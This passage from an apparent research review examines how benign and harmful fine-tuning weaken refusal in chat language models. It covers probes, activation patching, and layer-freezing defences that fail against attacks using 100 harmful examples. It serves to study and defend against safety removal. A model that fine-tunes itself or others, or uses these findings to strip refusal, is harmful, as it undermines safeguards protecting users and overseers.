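Cao and colleagues repeated the measurement with plain differences in means. In the models that weakened refusal, the frozen refusal direction kept 0.43 of its separation, compared with 0.88 in the other models. The harmfulness direction kept 1.01 in both groups.

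### How early the change comes

For one seed of each LoRA run, Cao and colleagues also tested the model after 25, 50 and 100 steps. Of these 40 runs, 22 ended with weakened refusal. In those 22, median retention at the template's last token had fallen to 0.50 after 25 steps (200 training examples) and ended at 0.45. Retention at the request's last token was between 0.97 and 1.15 at every checkpoint in all 40 runs.

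Compliance rose more slowly in the same 22 runs, with a median rise of 9 points after 25 steps, 18 after 50 and 22 at the end. Retention at step 25 was also a good predictor of whether a run would end with weakened refusal. In seven of the eight models, every run that did had lower retention at that step than every run that kept its refusal.

These checkpoints are much earlier than those of Du and colleagues, who first measured the refusal direction after about 16,700 examples. Most of the change at the template can evidently happen long before then.

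An internal change that comes before a change in behaviour doesn't necessarily cause it. The models in these tests always chose the most probable next word, so if training steadily lowers the probability of "Sorry", the answer stays the same until another word becomes more probable. The internal measure could therefore change first even if the same weight updates caused both changes.

### Which harmful requests get through

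The change at the template was largest for requests that the models answered. To compare individual requests, Cao and colleagues rescaled the probe's scores so that the aligned model's average was 0 for harmless requests and 1 for harmful ones.

One example request asks for the best tools for scraping email addresses. Llama-3.1-8B refused it before fine-tuning and answered with a list of tools after training on Alpaca. The request's score at its own last token rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.90, but its score at the template's last token fell from 0.65 to 0.01, the score of an average harmless request. The same fine-tuned model still refused to explain how to steal personal information for fraud, and that request's score at the template's last token rose only from 0.97 to 0.99.

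The same pattern holds across the models in which fine-tuning weakened refusal. At the template's last token, the median score was 0.39 for harmful requests that a model answered and 0.62 for those it still refused. At the request's last token, the median score for answered requests was 0.95, close to the median for refused requests.

Most of the answered requests were not borderline cases before fine-tuning. Cao and colleagues tested how well template scores separated answered requests from refused ones. Each model's median AUROC was between 0.70 and 0.96 with scores from the fine-tuned model, but only between 0.45 and 0.68 with the aligned model's scores for the same requests. The aligned model's scores are therefore a poor guide to which requests will be answered after fine-tuning.

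### What the checks cost the claim

Cao and colleagues repeated the analysis with other probes and other requests. The table gives median retention for some of these checks.

| Check | Request, refusal weakened | Request, refusal kept | Template, refusal weakened | Template, refusal kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen linear probe (main result) | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Refit linear probe | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
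| Frozen nonlinear probe | 1.02 | 1.01 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| XSTest prompts | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Requests from unseen sources | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Control probe for request length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

Refitting the probe recovers part of the loss, so the frozen probe's 0.38 overstates how much information the models lost at the template's last token.

Other information also weakens at the template. A frozen probe for request length kept 0.58 of its separation in the models that weakened refusal and 0.72 in those that kept it. Much of the loss at this position may therefore be a general effect of training on new answers. But the harmfulness probe follows refusal more closely than the length probe does. It ranks every model that weakened refusal below every model that kept it within all eight families of fine-tuned versions, compared with only two for the length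 probe.

The two probes also started from different levels, so subtracting one loss from the other wouldn't give a reliable estimate of the loss specific to harmfulness. In the aligned models, the length probe's AUROC was 0.89 to 0.94, which corresponds to a $d'$ of roughly 1.7 to 2.2 if scores are normally distributed. The harmfulness probe's AUROC rounded to 1.000, which corresponds to a $d'$ above 4.6 under the same assumption.

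**The result at the request's last token is weaker on unseen sources.** This is the most important check on the claim that models still recognize harm after fine-tuning. Cao and colleagues applied the same probes to harmful requests from StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench and to ordinary ones from No Robots and OpenAssistant. In the models that weakened refusal, median retention at that token was 0.84, a loss of about a sixth of the separation between harmful and ordinary requests. AUROC fell by at most 0.07.

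The probes were also less accurate on these requests before fine-tuning, with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.96. With their original thresholds, the probes at the request's last token detected only 27% to 51% of the unseen harmful requests. The nearly perfect results on the main set must therefore depend partly on differences between the datasets, such as style or final punctuation. A probe on the average of all the request's tokens depends less on how requests end, and its retention was still 0.90 to 1.02.

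The template probe made a different kind of error, flagging harmless prompts that look harmful. In the aligned models, it caught 97% to 99% of the unseen harmful requests, but it also flagged 47% to 83% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench-Hard. Models often refuse such prompts, so this supports the view that the template's last token encodes the model's inclination to refuse.

**The template result is less consistent on XSTest.** On its pairs of similarly worded safe and unsafe prompts, median retention at the template was 0.80 in models whose refusal weakened and 0.96 in those that kept it, a much smaller gap than on the main set. Among the fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, retention was slightly higher in those whose refusal weakened (0.94 against 0.91 for 8B, and 1.01 against 0.96 for 32B).

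None of these checks tests causation, and Cao and colleagues make no causal claim about either position. The change at the template may cause the weaker refusals or only accompany them.

Their conclusions about behaviour don't extend to models that reason before answering. They fine-tuned one such model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, but training on the instruction datasets made it almost stop reasoning, so its answers before and after training were not comparable. The probe results resembled those from the other models, with retention after instruction training of 1.01 to 1.04 at the request's last token and 0.60 to 0.70 at the template's last token.

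### DataShield's compliance direction

In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion from fewer measurements. They propose that benign fine-tuning makes a model more compliant in general but leaves its recognition of harm in place. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) found that fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples could raise the attack success rate against Llama 3 to 75%, and it also attributes the damage to the output side of the model.

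Zhang and colleagues use two directions, one for harmfulness and one for compliance. For the harmfulness direction, they take hidden states at the request's last token and subtract the average for harmful requests from the average for harmless ones, so a higher score means a request looks less harmful. For the compliance direction, they pair harmful requests with compliant and refusing answers, average the hidden states over each answer's tokens, and subtract the refusing average from the compliant one.

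They then projected the hidden state of the last input token of harmful prompts onto both directions, before and after fine-tuning Llama 3 8B. The harmfulness score rose very slightly and stayed near zero, while the compliance score rose much more, starting in the middle layers.

This agrees with the results of Cao and colleagues, but it is weaker evidence because it comes from one model. The projections are also for harmful prompts only, so we can't tell from them whether the gap between harmful and harmless prompts changed. The two directions may also have different natural scales, so a larger change along one may not be more important. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the projections don't settle whether the model now takes harmful prompts for harmless ones. For that, they rely on a plot of the main dimensions of variation, where harmful and harmless prompts still form separate groups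 after fine-tuning.

They also plot four kinds of example, which harmfulness and compliance separate: harmful and harmless prompts, each with a compliant or a refusing answer. The harmfulness part of this result follows from the design, because the same prompts appear with both answers. A prompt's last token can't attend to the answer after it, so the token's projection is identical in both cases. The test by Zhao and colleagues is more informative because it used requests that the model itself had wrongly answered or refused.

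Better support for the compliance direction comes from using it to choose training data. Zhang and colleagues scored each example by how much further along the direction its answer lay than the original model's answer would. To save compute, they used the prompt's last token to approximate the original model's answer. They then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on different sets of 1,000 Dolly examples. On one benchmark, the attack success rate was 13% for the original model. It rose to 91% after fine-tuning on the highest-scoring examples and 37% with random ones, but fell to 2% with the lowest-scoring ones.

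The score therefore predicts which benign data will do damage, but compliance itself may not be the reason. The highest-scoring examples had longer answers and were more often brainstorming or open questions, while the lowest-scoring ones were mostly classification, extraction and questions about a supplied text. The format of the answers could explain some of the difference. Cao and colleagues found a similar split between instruction data and exam-style tasks.

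### Audio models and the disagreement over text

Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026), in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, studied three models that answer spoken questions. Each model has an encoder that turns sound into vectors and a language model that processes them, and they fine-tuned only the language model. Kimi-Audio answered 5% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and 87% after training on the quarter of a spoken question set that was closest in meaning to harmful prompts. Training on a random quarter left the rate at 5%.

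Roh and colleagues concluded that fine-tuned audio models still detect harm but stop refusing. For one model, Audio Flamingo 3, they have fairly direct evidence that the refusal signal weakened. They extracted a refusal direction by comparing harmful requests that the original model refused with those it answered. The average projection onto this direction in a late layer fell from about 186 in the original model to 34 in a fine-tuned version that answered 20% of harmful requests, and to 8 in one that answered 32%.

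The results for Qwen2.5-Omni are harder to interpret. The original model answered only one of the 520 harmful requests, so one side of the comparison has a single example. Roh and colleagues report that training on text transcripts suppressed refusal in this model more deeply than training on audio. But in the one setting where they give both numbers, the projection fell slightly further after audio training (from about 310 to 37) than after text training (to 42), although the text-trained model answered more harmful requests (16% against 9%).

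They infer, rather than measure, that the language model still recognises harm, because the frozen encoder sends it the same vectors before and after training. But the language model's weights changed, so it could process those vectors differently. A stronger hint is that adding a system prompt with an instruction to refuse harmful requests cut the fine-tuned models' attack success rate on AdvBench to below 1%. However, this test used only harmful requests, so a prompt that made the models refuse everything would also have lowered the rate.

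Roh and colleagues contrast their result with text models, where they say fine-tuning "overwrites both detection and refusal in a shared parameter space". Cao and colleagues dispute this because they found that the harmfulness signal at the request survived in all 138 of their text models.

The two papers that Roh and colleagues cite don't settle their claim, because both measure damage by the models' answers, which can't show whether a model stopped recognizing harmful requests or stopped refusing them. Qi and colleagues scored the answers of fine-tuned models. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, used hidden states and gradients to find benign examples that resemble harmful ones. Training Llama 2 on 100 such examples from Alpaca raised its attack success rate to 71%, compared with 13% for random examples.

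Because detection and refusal share weights, fine-tuning can damage both, but it won't necessarily do so. Cao and colleagues measured detection directly and found it mostly intact, so their evidence is much better on this point. Even in the audio study, text training left the refusal signal in one version of Audio Flamingo 3 close to its original strength, which counts against a general rule that fine-tuning damages both. None of the 138 models was trained for more than 200 steps, so longer training could still eventually erode detection as well.

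## Harmful fine-tuning: what attacked models still recognise

Most of a model's representation of harm seems to survive harmful fine-tuning, even though this training works directly against refusal. There is less evidence for this than for benign fine-tuning, and some of what survives was already there before the model had any safety training.

### Training a model to accept harmful requests

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned chat models to accept harmful requests and report that, although the models now answered these requests, the fine-tuning had "minimal impact" on their internal belief that the requests were harmful. They define this belief by whether the hidden state at the request's last token is closer to the cluster for refused harmful requests or the cluster for accepted harmless ones.

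On their project page, Zhao and colleagues make the broader claim that the training also had little effect on the models' internal belief about refusal. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that hidden states at the template's last token group by whether the model refuses. If a model now accepts harmful requests, the hidden states for those requests at that token should have moved to the accepted group.

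The narrower claim, about harmfulness at the request's last token, is more plausible. It agrees with Cao and colleagues' results on benign fine-tuning, where a frozen probe still separated harmful from harmless requests at that token in all 138 models.

### A ranking that survives and a threshold that fails

Lee and colleagues measured at the template's last token instead. They attacked six chat models: Llama-3.1-8B, Tulu-3-8B, two sizes of OLMo-2, Qwen2.5-14B and Yi-1.5-9B. Before the attack, the models refused 91% to 100% of harmful test requests. After LoRA training on 100 harmful examples, they refused at most 6%.

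For the probes, Lee and colleagues used 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts from the same collection. These are harder to tell apart than the usual AdvBench and Alpaca prompts. A classifier that only counts words can separate AdvBench from Alpaca with an AUROC of 0.992, but it reached only 0.83 to 0.85 on the prompts from a single collection.

They fitted probes at four depths in each original model and applied them unchanged to three attacked copies of that model, which gave the 72 readings mentioned earlier. The probes' AUROC was between 0.750 and 0.995, and it was higher than the word-count classifier's in 67 of the 72 readings. But in 49 readings, the probes' accuracy at the original threshold was at most 0.60, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

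Both results can hold because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If fine-tuning lowers every score by the same large amount, AUROC stays the same, but the probe classifies everything as harmless and is right half the time.

Something close to this happened in the attacked models. Lee and colleagues also measured accuracy on a set with twice as many harmful prompts as harmless ones, where calling every prompt harmless gives an accuracy of 0.33. Several accuracies at the old threshold were between 0.33 and 0.39. When they set a new threshold using only harmless prompts, accuracy rose in many cases, to as much as 0.97, but fell in some. The shift therefore explains much, but not all, of the failure.

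The AUROC values are probably too high, because Lee and colleagues tested each probe on the same 400 prompts used to fit it, and some of the overfitting could carry over to the attacked model. In a stricter test on Llama-3.1-8B with new prompts, AUROC was 0.82 to 0.94, compared with 0.81 for word counts.

### What base models can already separate

Lee and colleagues also fitted new probes on the base versions of three of their models, using the same prompts and chat template. These base versions had not been trained to follow instructions or refuse requests. The table gives the range over the three models and four depths. For the last column, I converted AUROC to $d'$, assuming normally distributed scores.

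| Classifier | AUROC | Approximate $d'$ |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts, no model | 0.834–0.846 | 1.4 |
| Probe on the base model | 0.907–0.944 | 1.9–2.2 |
| Probe on the chat model | 0.946–0.976 | 2.3–2.8 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that the separation that survives an attack comes from pre-training. This considerably weakens the claim that attacked models still recognise harm. A base model separates the prompts at about 0.93 without having learned to refuse, so an attacked model that separates them at 0.90 could have lost everything its safety training added. The probe would then show only that 100 examples had not erased the model's general knowledge of language, which would be unsurprising.

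AUROC somewhat understates the difference between base and chat models, because it compresses differences between large separations. In terms of $d'$, the chat models separated the prompts about a fifth better on average. Every chat model had a higher AUROC than its base model at every depth, by 0.026 to 0.043. This gain could come from instruction training as well as safety training.

The comparison also doesn't show whether the chat model's encoding dates from pre-training. Lee and colleagues tested the attacked models with probes from the original chat models, and a probe that still works without refitting suggests that the chat model's encoding survived the attack. But they fitted new probes on the base models, and testing for the same encoding there would require applying the chat model's probe without refitting it.

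Base models may separate harmful from harmless prompts partly by features that have little to do with harm. Wang and colleagues traced the accuracy of harmfulness probes to two surface patterns, the way instructions are phrased and words common in malicious requests. A base model would represent both. But Lee and colleagues' base models beat the word-count classifier by at least 0.061, so their hidden states contain information beyond vocabulary.

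Later training seems to change how a harmfulness direction affects a model's behaviour, as well as how well it separates harmful from harmless requests. *harmfulness directions in olmo*, a forum post on checkpoints of the open OLMo model, extracted directions at different stages of training and used them to steer the finished chat model. Directions from late in pre-training had modest effects, while those from any checkpoint after pre-training worked much better. This is consistent with a base model already having information about harm, which later training connects to behaviour. But the direction may also have rotated after pre-training, which could explain why earlier versions were less effective on the finished model.

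### Decodable, reported and used

To say that a model "recognises harm" can mean several things, and a model may do one without the others.

- **Decodable:** a probe can separate harmful from harmless requests using the model's hidden states.
- **Reported:** the model gives the right answer when someone asks whether a request could cause harm.
- **Used:** the model's information about harm affects how it answers the request itself.

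Nearly all the evidence about attacked models, including the clusters of Zhao and colleagues and the frozen probes of Lee and colleagues, is about decodability. Cao and colleagues are careful to say in their own study that a probe measures "what the model's states carry, not what the model uses".

There is less evidence about attacked models' explicit judgements of harm. In their reply-inversion test, Zhao and colleagues asked models directly whether a request could cause harm, but the results described earlier are for models that hadn't gone through harmful fine-tuning. *GRP-Obliteration* (2026) reports that a model rated prompts as less harmful after training had removed its safety behaviour. The model may have become worse at recognising harm, or the training may have made it more lenient in everything it writes, including ratings. Probing the model's hidden states on the same prompts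 would help distinguish these explanations.

*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) asked fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 to assess themselves. Models that gave more harmful answers also described themselves as more harmful, with a correlation of 0.79. A model can therefore behave badly after fine-tuning and still report that it does. However, a model could describe its own conduct accurately and still misjudge whether individual requests are harmful.

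The hardest question to answer is whether a model uses its information about harm. In the original chat models, steering a harmless request along the harmfulness direction causes a refusal, so the direction can affect behaviour there. Steering an attacked model in the same way would test this directly. If refusals returned, the link from harmfulness to refusal would still work to some extent, and the attack must have weakened the signal before that link. Otherwise, the attack would have broken the link itself. The experiments of Lee and colleagues are less direct, because patching changes all the information that reaches the later layers, and freezing protects the layers where information about harm first appears.

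### Where the signal itself is damaged

Some attacks do seem to damage the signal that probes detect. In *No Two Devils Alike*, Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned copies of Llama 2 7B Chat in two ways, each with only ten examples. One set paired harmful requests with compliant answers, and the other gave the model a new identity. Both attacks raised the average harmfulness of the model's answers from nearly 1 to about 4.5 on a 1-to-5 scale.

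Leong and colleagues computed a difference in means at the last input token in every layer of the original model, then used it as a probe on the attacked copies. In the original model, the probe separated harmful from harmless requests well from about layer 14 of 32 onwards. It worked almost as well in the copy with a new identity. In the copy trained on harmful requests, it worked well in the middle layers but much worse above layer 19. The two attacks therefore caused different internal damage, even though the copies behaved about equally badly.

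Leong and colleagues also measured how far the hidden states had moved. Training on harmful requests moved the states for harmful prompts much further than those for harmless ones, while training the model to adopt a new identity moved both by about the same distance. They infer that the identity training shifted the states at right angles to the harmfulness direction. Equal distances don't establish this, because all the states could have shifted together along that direction. However, one of their measures of the probe's performance depended on a fixed threshold, and a large shift along the direction would probably have lowered the probe's score on that measure.

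Lee and colleagues' results also suggest more damage in later layers. In OLMo-2-7B, even with a new threshold, the frozen probe's accuracy after the attack was 0.96 to 0.97 at layer 9 but only 0.63 to 0.70 at layer 24. The original model was no harder to read at layer 24, where a new probe had an AUROC of 0.976, compared with 0.946 at layer 9.

Both groups measured this damage at the end of the template, where hidden states reflect the model's behaviour more than the content of the request. Leong and colleagues say they probed for harmfulness, but in the later layers at this token their probe may mostly measure refusal. If so, a falling score would just show that the model no longer refuses. I know of no comparable result for the request's last token, so these cases don't contradict Zhao and colleagues. They do show that a probe's result depends on the layer, token and attack.

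### Restoring refusal with the original model's hidden states

Lee and colleagues used activation patching to find where in the network an attack takes effect, which probes can't show. Activation patching replaces one model's hidden states with another's. The researchers ran the original and the attacked model on the same text. At one chosen layer, they replaced the attacked model's hidden states with the original's, first for the whole prompt and then for each new token of the answer. The attacked model's remaining layers processed the original's states as usual.

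If the patch is at layer 15, the original model computes the hidden state up to that layer, and the attacked model's later layers process it from there. If the result is a refusal, those later layers can still turn the original model's hidden state into a refusal, even though fine-tuning has changed their weights. If the model still complies, the changes in the later layers are enough to prevent refusal.

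In Llama-3.1-8B, patching in the original model's hidden states at layer 12 or earlier restored refusal for at most 5% of harmful prompts, but patching at layer 15 restored it for 77% to 91%. From layer 18 onwards, the refusal rate was at least 90%, close to the original model's. Patching in hidden states from a harmless prompt had almost no effect, so the recovery depended on what the original model had computed from a harmful prompt and wasn't a side effect of patching itself.

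Lee and colleagues define the transition depth as the first measured layer where patching restores at least half of the refusal rate it restores at the last layer. After attacks with 100 examples, the average transition was between 47% and 81% of the way through the network, depending on the model. In every model, the transition was shallower after the smallest successful attack than after 100 examples. But it didn't deepen steadily in between, and the average was the same after 50 examples as after 100. In Llama, the transition was at layer 12 after training on five examples and at about layer 17 on average after training on 100.

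A full patch restores the original model's entire hidden state, including whatever it had computed about harm, refusal and the subject of the request, so it can't show which of these the attack removed. Lee and colleagues therefore also tried restoring only the one direction that best summarised the difference between the original and attacked states. In Llama and Yi, this brought back at most 39% of the refusal that a full patch did. In OLMo-2-13B, it brought back 89% at one layer and all of it at another. The attack therefore removes something close to one direction in some models and something more complicated in others.

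### Freezing the layers up to the transition

Patching showed that restoring the hidden state at layer 15 restores refusal. This suggests that a company that offers fine-tuning could defend against attacks by freezing every layer up to that point, so that training can't damage the state. Shen Li and colleagues had already proposed freezing a band of middle layers, and found that it largely preserved refusal. But they had tested it on backdoor data and ordinary instructions, not on a plain set of harmful requests and answers.

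Lee and colleagues froze each model's layers up to about its transition depth and repeated the attack with 100 harmful examples. Freezing protects the model during training, unlike their attempts to repair its weights afterwards. For the results in the table, Llama Guard, a separate safety classifier, judged whether answers were unsafe. The ranges cover three training runs.

| Model | Layers frozen | Refusal before attack | Refusal after attack, frozen | Unsafe answers after attack, not frozen | Unsafe answers after attack, frozen |
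|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | first 18 of 32 | 92–96% | 0–1% | 94–98% | 89–92% |
| Tulu-3-8B | first 16 of 32 | 99–100% | 0–3% | 89–94% | 53–74% |
| OLMo-2-7B | first 17 of 32 | 99–100% | 0–2% | 84–94% | 49–72% |
| OLMo-2-13B | first 21 of 40 | 99–100% | 0–1% | 89–95% | 23–63% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | first 32 of 48 | 97–99% | 0% | 92–98% | 65–84% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | first 40 of 48 | 91–93% | 0–1% | 87–96% | 70–86% |

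Freezing did not preserve refusal in any of the six models. It also failed under full fine-tuning of Llama, and when applied to the middle bands that Li and colleagues had recommended for four other models.

The defence fails because patching only shows where one particular attack did its damage, and another attack can do it in different layers. In the first attack, training could change any layer. The earlier layers stopped producing the state that leads the later layers to refuse, so the later layers didn't need to be trained to suppress refusal. With the earlier layers frozen, training could reduce its loss only by changing the later ones, and this was enough for the attack to succeed.

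Lee and colleagues checked this by repeating the patching test on the Llama models they had attacked with the first 18 layers frozen. The transition had moved from layer 15 to layer 27 or 28. Patching in the original model's hidden states at layers 18, 21 and 24 no longer restored refusal, because the damage now lay above them. When they froze only the first six layers, the transition stayed at layer 15.

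Another of their tests helps explain why such late changes work. In the original models they tested, removing the refusal direction at the final layer alone eliminated refusal. The refusal signal stays in the residual stream until the model chooses its first word, so even the last layer can cancel it. When Lee and colleagues trained only the last layer, refusal still fell to 13% or less in four of the six models. The exceptions were the two OLMo models. The smaller one still refused 66% to 73% of harmful requests, and the larger one refused 90% to 96%.

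Freezing was more useful than it appears from the refusal rates alone. Unsafe answers became less common in every model, though only slightly in Llama. Freezing the same number of layers at the other end of the network had much less effect. Across the six models, the share of answers that were neither refusals nor unsafe rose from 7% to 30%. Two thirds of these included a legal or ethical warning. For example, one model repeated a request for a program to steal company data and added that this "is highly illegal and unethical".

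These models are also the clearest evidence that information about harm can be present without leading to refusal. For any given prompt, the frozen layers produce the same hidden states as in the original model at every token. Any probe that detected harmfulness in Llama's first 18 layers before the attack would therefore give the same scores afterwards, yet the attacked model refused at most 1% of harmful requests. The warnings suggest that some of the information still affected the wording of answers.

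Freezing works much better against small amounts of harmful data. After training on five harmful examples, Llama with its first 18 layers frozen refused 91% to 96% of harmful requests, compared with at most 5% without freezing. The protection held at ten examples but collapsed by 25. OLMo-2-7B still refused 95% to 98% after 25 examples, while Tulu and Qwen kept only part of their refusal.

Lee and colleagues also tested a more realistic case, in which a customer's training data is mostly ordinary but contains some harmful examples. Each run used 100 examples in total. The table gives the refusal rates for Llama.

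| Harmful share of the data | Nothing frozen | First 18 layers frozen | Last 18 layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0–10% | 74–92% | 2–6% |
| 15% | 0–2% | 8–14% | 0–2% |
| 35% | 0–2% | 0–4% | 0–2% |

When 5% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, freezing the first 18 layers preserved most of the model's refusal behaviour, and the model still learned its task. Its average loss on new examples fell from 1.94 to between 1.52 and 1.56, compared with 1.44 to 1.53 when no layers were frozen.

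The shallower transitions after the smallest attacks suggest a possible explanation. A few harmful examples may weaken refusal mostly by changing the early layers, which the freeze prevents, and may be too few to train the later layers to suppress refusal. Lee and colleagues didn't test this directly.

They conclude that freezing protects a customer whose data is accidentally a few per cent harmful, but doesn't stop an attacker, who can choose the percentage. However, the number of harmful examples may matter more than the percentage. Each of these runs used 100 examples, so 5% was five examples and 15% was fifteen. The results fit those for purely harmful data, where protection held at ten examples and was gone by 25. If the number matters more, freezing would probably not help a customer with 10,000 training examples, of which 5%, or 500, are harmful.

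## Which step between recognising harm and refusing breaks

If a fine-tuned model still separates harmful requests from harmless ones but answers both, the failure lies between recognising harm and refusing. In an aligned model, information about the request has to reach the template's last token and then make words of refusal more likely than the start of an answer. Fine-tuning could interfere with either step.

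### From the request to the template

*Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* (Leong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) studied attention in six Gemma, Llama and Mistral chat models. At the template's last token, each of a model's many attention heads assigns weights to all earlier tokens and adds up their vectors, called values, in proportion to those weights. On harmful requests, many heads moved weight from the request to the template. In Llama 3 8B, for example, one head's attention shifted from the noun "tea" in the request to the word "assistant" in the template.

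To test whether this shift matters, Leong and colleagues paired each harmful request with a harmless one of the same length. They ran the harmful request but replaced the values from either the request or the template with the corresponding values from the harmless one. They measured the model's inclination to comply from the final hidden state at the template's last token, so they did not replace that token's values. Replacing template values in a few heads made the model much more inclined to comply. Replacing request values had far less effect in most models, even across many heads.

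The last token therefore seems to get most of its information about harm from other template tokens, which collected it from the request earlier. Replacing the template values throughout generation led the models to answer harmful requests about as often as specialised jailbreaks did, and more often than the jailbreaks did for the two Llama 3 models.

Leong and colleagues also strengthened the signal by adding the harmfulness direction whenever a probe detected harmful content during the answer. This cut the success rate of PAIR, an automated jailbreak, against Gemma 2 9B from 94% to 12%. Later steps can evidently still produce a refusal if the signal reaches them.

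### From the template to words of refusal

Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, compared 18 chat models with their base versions. They examined what the attention and MLP parts of each layer add to the residual stream just before the answer. A linear probe measured how well each addition separates harmful from harmless prompts. To measure its effect on refusal, they used the logit lens, which converts an intermediate hidden state $h$ into word scores $z(h)$ as if it were the final one:

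$$\mathrm{RES}(h) = \log\sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} e^{z_r(h)} - \log\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} e^{z_c(h)}$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is a set of tokens that usually begin refusals, and $\mathcal{C}$ is a set that usually begin compliant answers. The refusal writing of an attention or MLP part is the change in this score across that part. Weng and colleagues subtracted the average refusal writing for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones, so a part that pushes all prompts equally towards refusal has a difference of zero.

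Probes could read harmfulness more easily from attention than from MLPs in all 36 models, especially in early layers. In all 18 chat models, MLPs wrote more strongly towards refusal words than attention did. They also did so more strongly than the MLPs in the corresponding base models, but the probes were not systematically more accurate on the chat models. Post-training therefore seems to build the link from harm to refusal more than it improves the recognition of harm. Positive writing towards refusal words was 1.1 times as strong as towards 16 matched sets of control words in the base models, and 4.2 times as strong in the chat models.

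The last quarter of the layers accounted for a median of 23% of positive MLP refusal writing in the base models and 64% in the chat models, but only the chat models received a chat template. When Weng and colleagues gave both versions of six models identical plain text, refusal writing was still stronger in every chat model, but the last quarter's share was higher in the chat model in only two of the six pairs. The prompt format therefore partly determines where refusal forms. The logit lens also misses early contributions that later layers convert into words, which makes refusal seem to form later than it does.

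*Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) gives a partly different account. It reports that MLP outputs point towards the refusal direction on both harmful and harmless prompts, while some attention heads do so mainly on harmful ones. On this view, MLPs supply a constant push towards refusal and attention adjusts it. The two results may be compatible, because this paper uses cosine similarity, which ignores magnitude. An MLP's output could push harder towards refusal on harmful prompts without changing direction.

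### Cutting the path between attention and MLPs

Weng and colleagues then tested whether attention affects refusal through later MLPs. For each pair of prompts, they inserted attention outputs from the harmful prompt into the run on the harmless one, or the reverse, at chosen layers. They repeated this while keeping the MLP outputs at selected later layers at their original values. If attention acts through those MLPs, keeping their outputs fixed should block its effect on refusal.

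The table shows the share of the effect that this blocked. Ranges cover the two directions. The Llama figures are only for inserting harmful outputs, because the reverse had no clear effect to block.

| Model | Selected MLP layers held fixed | Random later MLP layers held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65–69% | 30% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 82–87% | 74–84% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 11–19% | – |

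Inserting attention outputs from harmful requests also changed Gemma 4 12B's answers, raising its refusals of harmless requests from 14 to 58 out of 100. When the selected MLPs were also held fixed, it refused 16. In a further test on three models, holding MLP outputs fixed blocked 27% to 83% of the effect. Holding attention outputs fixed at the same layers blocked at most 19%, and in two models it made the effect larger.

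This is good evidence for a path from attention to MLPs in three of the four models. It is weaker evidence that particular MLP layers write refusal, because randomly chosen later layers blocked nearly as much of the effect in Gemma and three quarters as much in Llama. In Qwen3.5-9B, most of the effect took some other route.

Weng and colleagues also combined their measurements into a recognition score from attention and a refusal score from MLPs, and used these to compare jailbreaks. ReNeLLM, which hides a request inside another task, produced low scores on both. PAIR and AutoDAN produced higher recognition scores than ReNeLLM but still had low refusal scores. These scores could help show which step fails in a fine-tuned model, though Weng and colleagues applied them only to jailbreaks and unnecessary refusals.

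### A hundred ordinary examples

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues argue that benign fine-tuning breaks the end of this path, where the model turns its internal information into words. They started from the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and trained some copies further on either 256 or about 10,000 refusals. These copies answered none of the harmful requests in HEx-PHI, a safety benchmark. They then fine-tuned every copy on 100 Alpaca examples for five epochs, which took only 25 updates when all weights were trained.

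| Starting model | Attack success before | After full fine-tuning | After LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, as released | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% |
| Llama, 256 extra refusals | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% |
| Llama, 10,000 extra refusals | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% |
| Qwen, as released | 7.3% | 63.6% | 4.5% |
| Qwen, 256 extra refusals | 0% | 72.4% | 0.1% |
| Qwen, 10,000 extra refusals | 0% | 67.5% | 2.5% |

The result appeared with more than one dataset and more than one kind of safety training. Full fine-tuning on Dolly did similar damage, and attack success rose from 0% to 67% in a Llama model aligned with preference data instead of example refusals. The damage also occurred without unusual examples. Guo and colleagues selected the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful training, and attack success in the Llama models still reached 53% to 55%.

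They describe the loss of ordinary ability as mild by comparison. That is fair for Qwen, which lost 3 to 5 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing scores 25%. But the Llama models lost 14 to 16 points, so some of their internal changes may reflect general damage rather than damage to refusal.

### Sharpness in the last layer

Guo and colleagues first looked for the weights to which refusal is most sensitive. For each harmful prompt $x_i$ and refusal $y_i$, they computed the gradient $g_i$ of the refusal's log-probability with respect to one block of weights. They averaged over prompts to get an empirical Fisher matrix, and used its largest eigenvalue as the block's sharpness:

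$$\hat F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i g_i^{\top}, \qquad g_i = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i), \qquad \text{sharpness} = \lambda_{\max}(\hat F)$$

High sharpness means that a small change to the weights in some direction can greatly change how likely the refusal is. Extra refusal training had reduced sharpness about a hundredfold in most layers. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, it fell further in the middle layers but rose 11.2-fold in the last layer's MLP output matrix. When a model trained on SciQ, a set of science questions, was fine-tuned in the same way, sharpness for the correct SciQ answers rose only 1.2-fold in the last layer.

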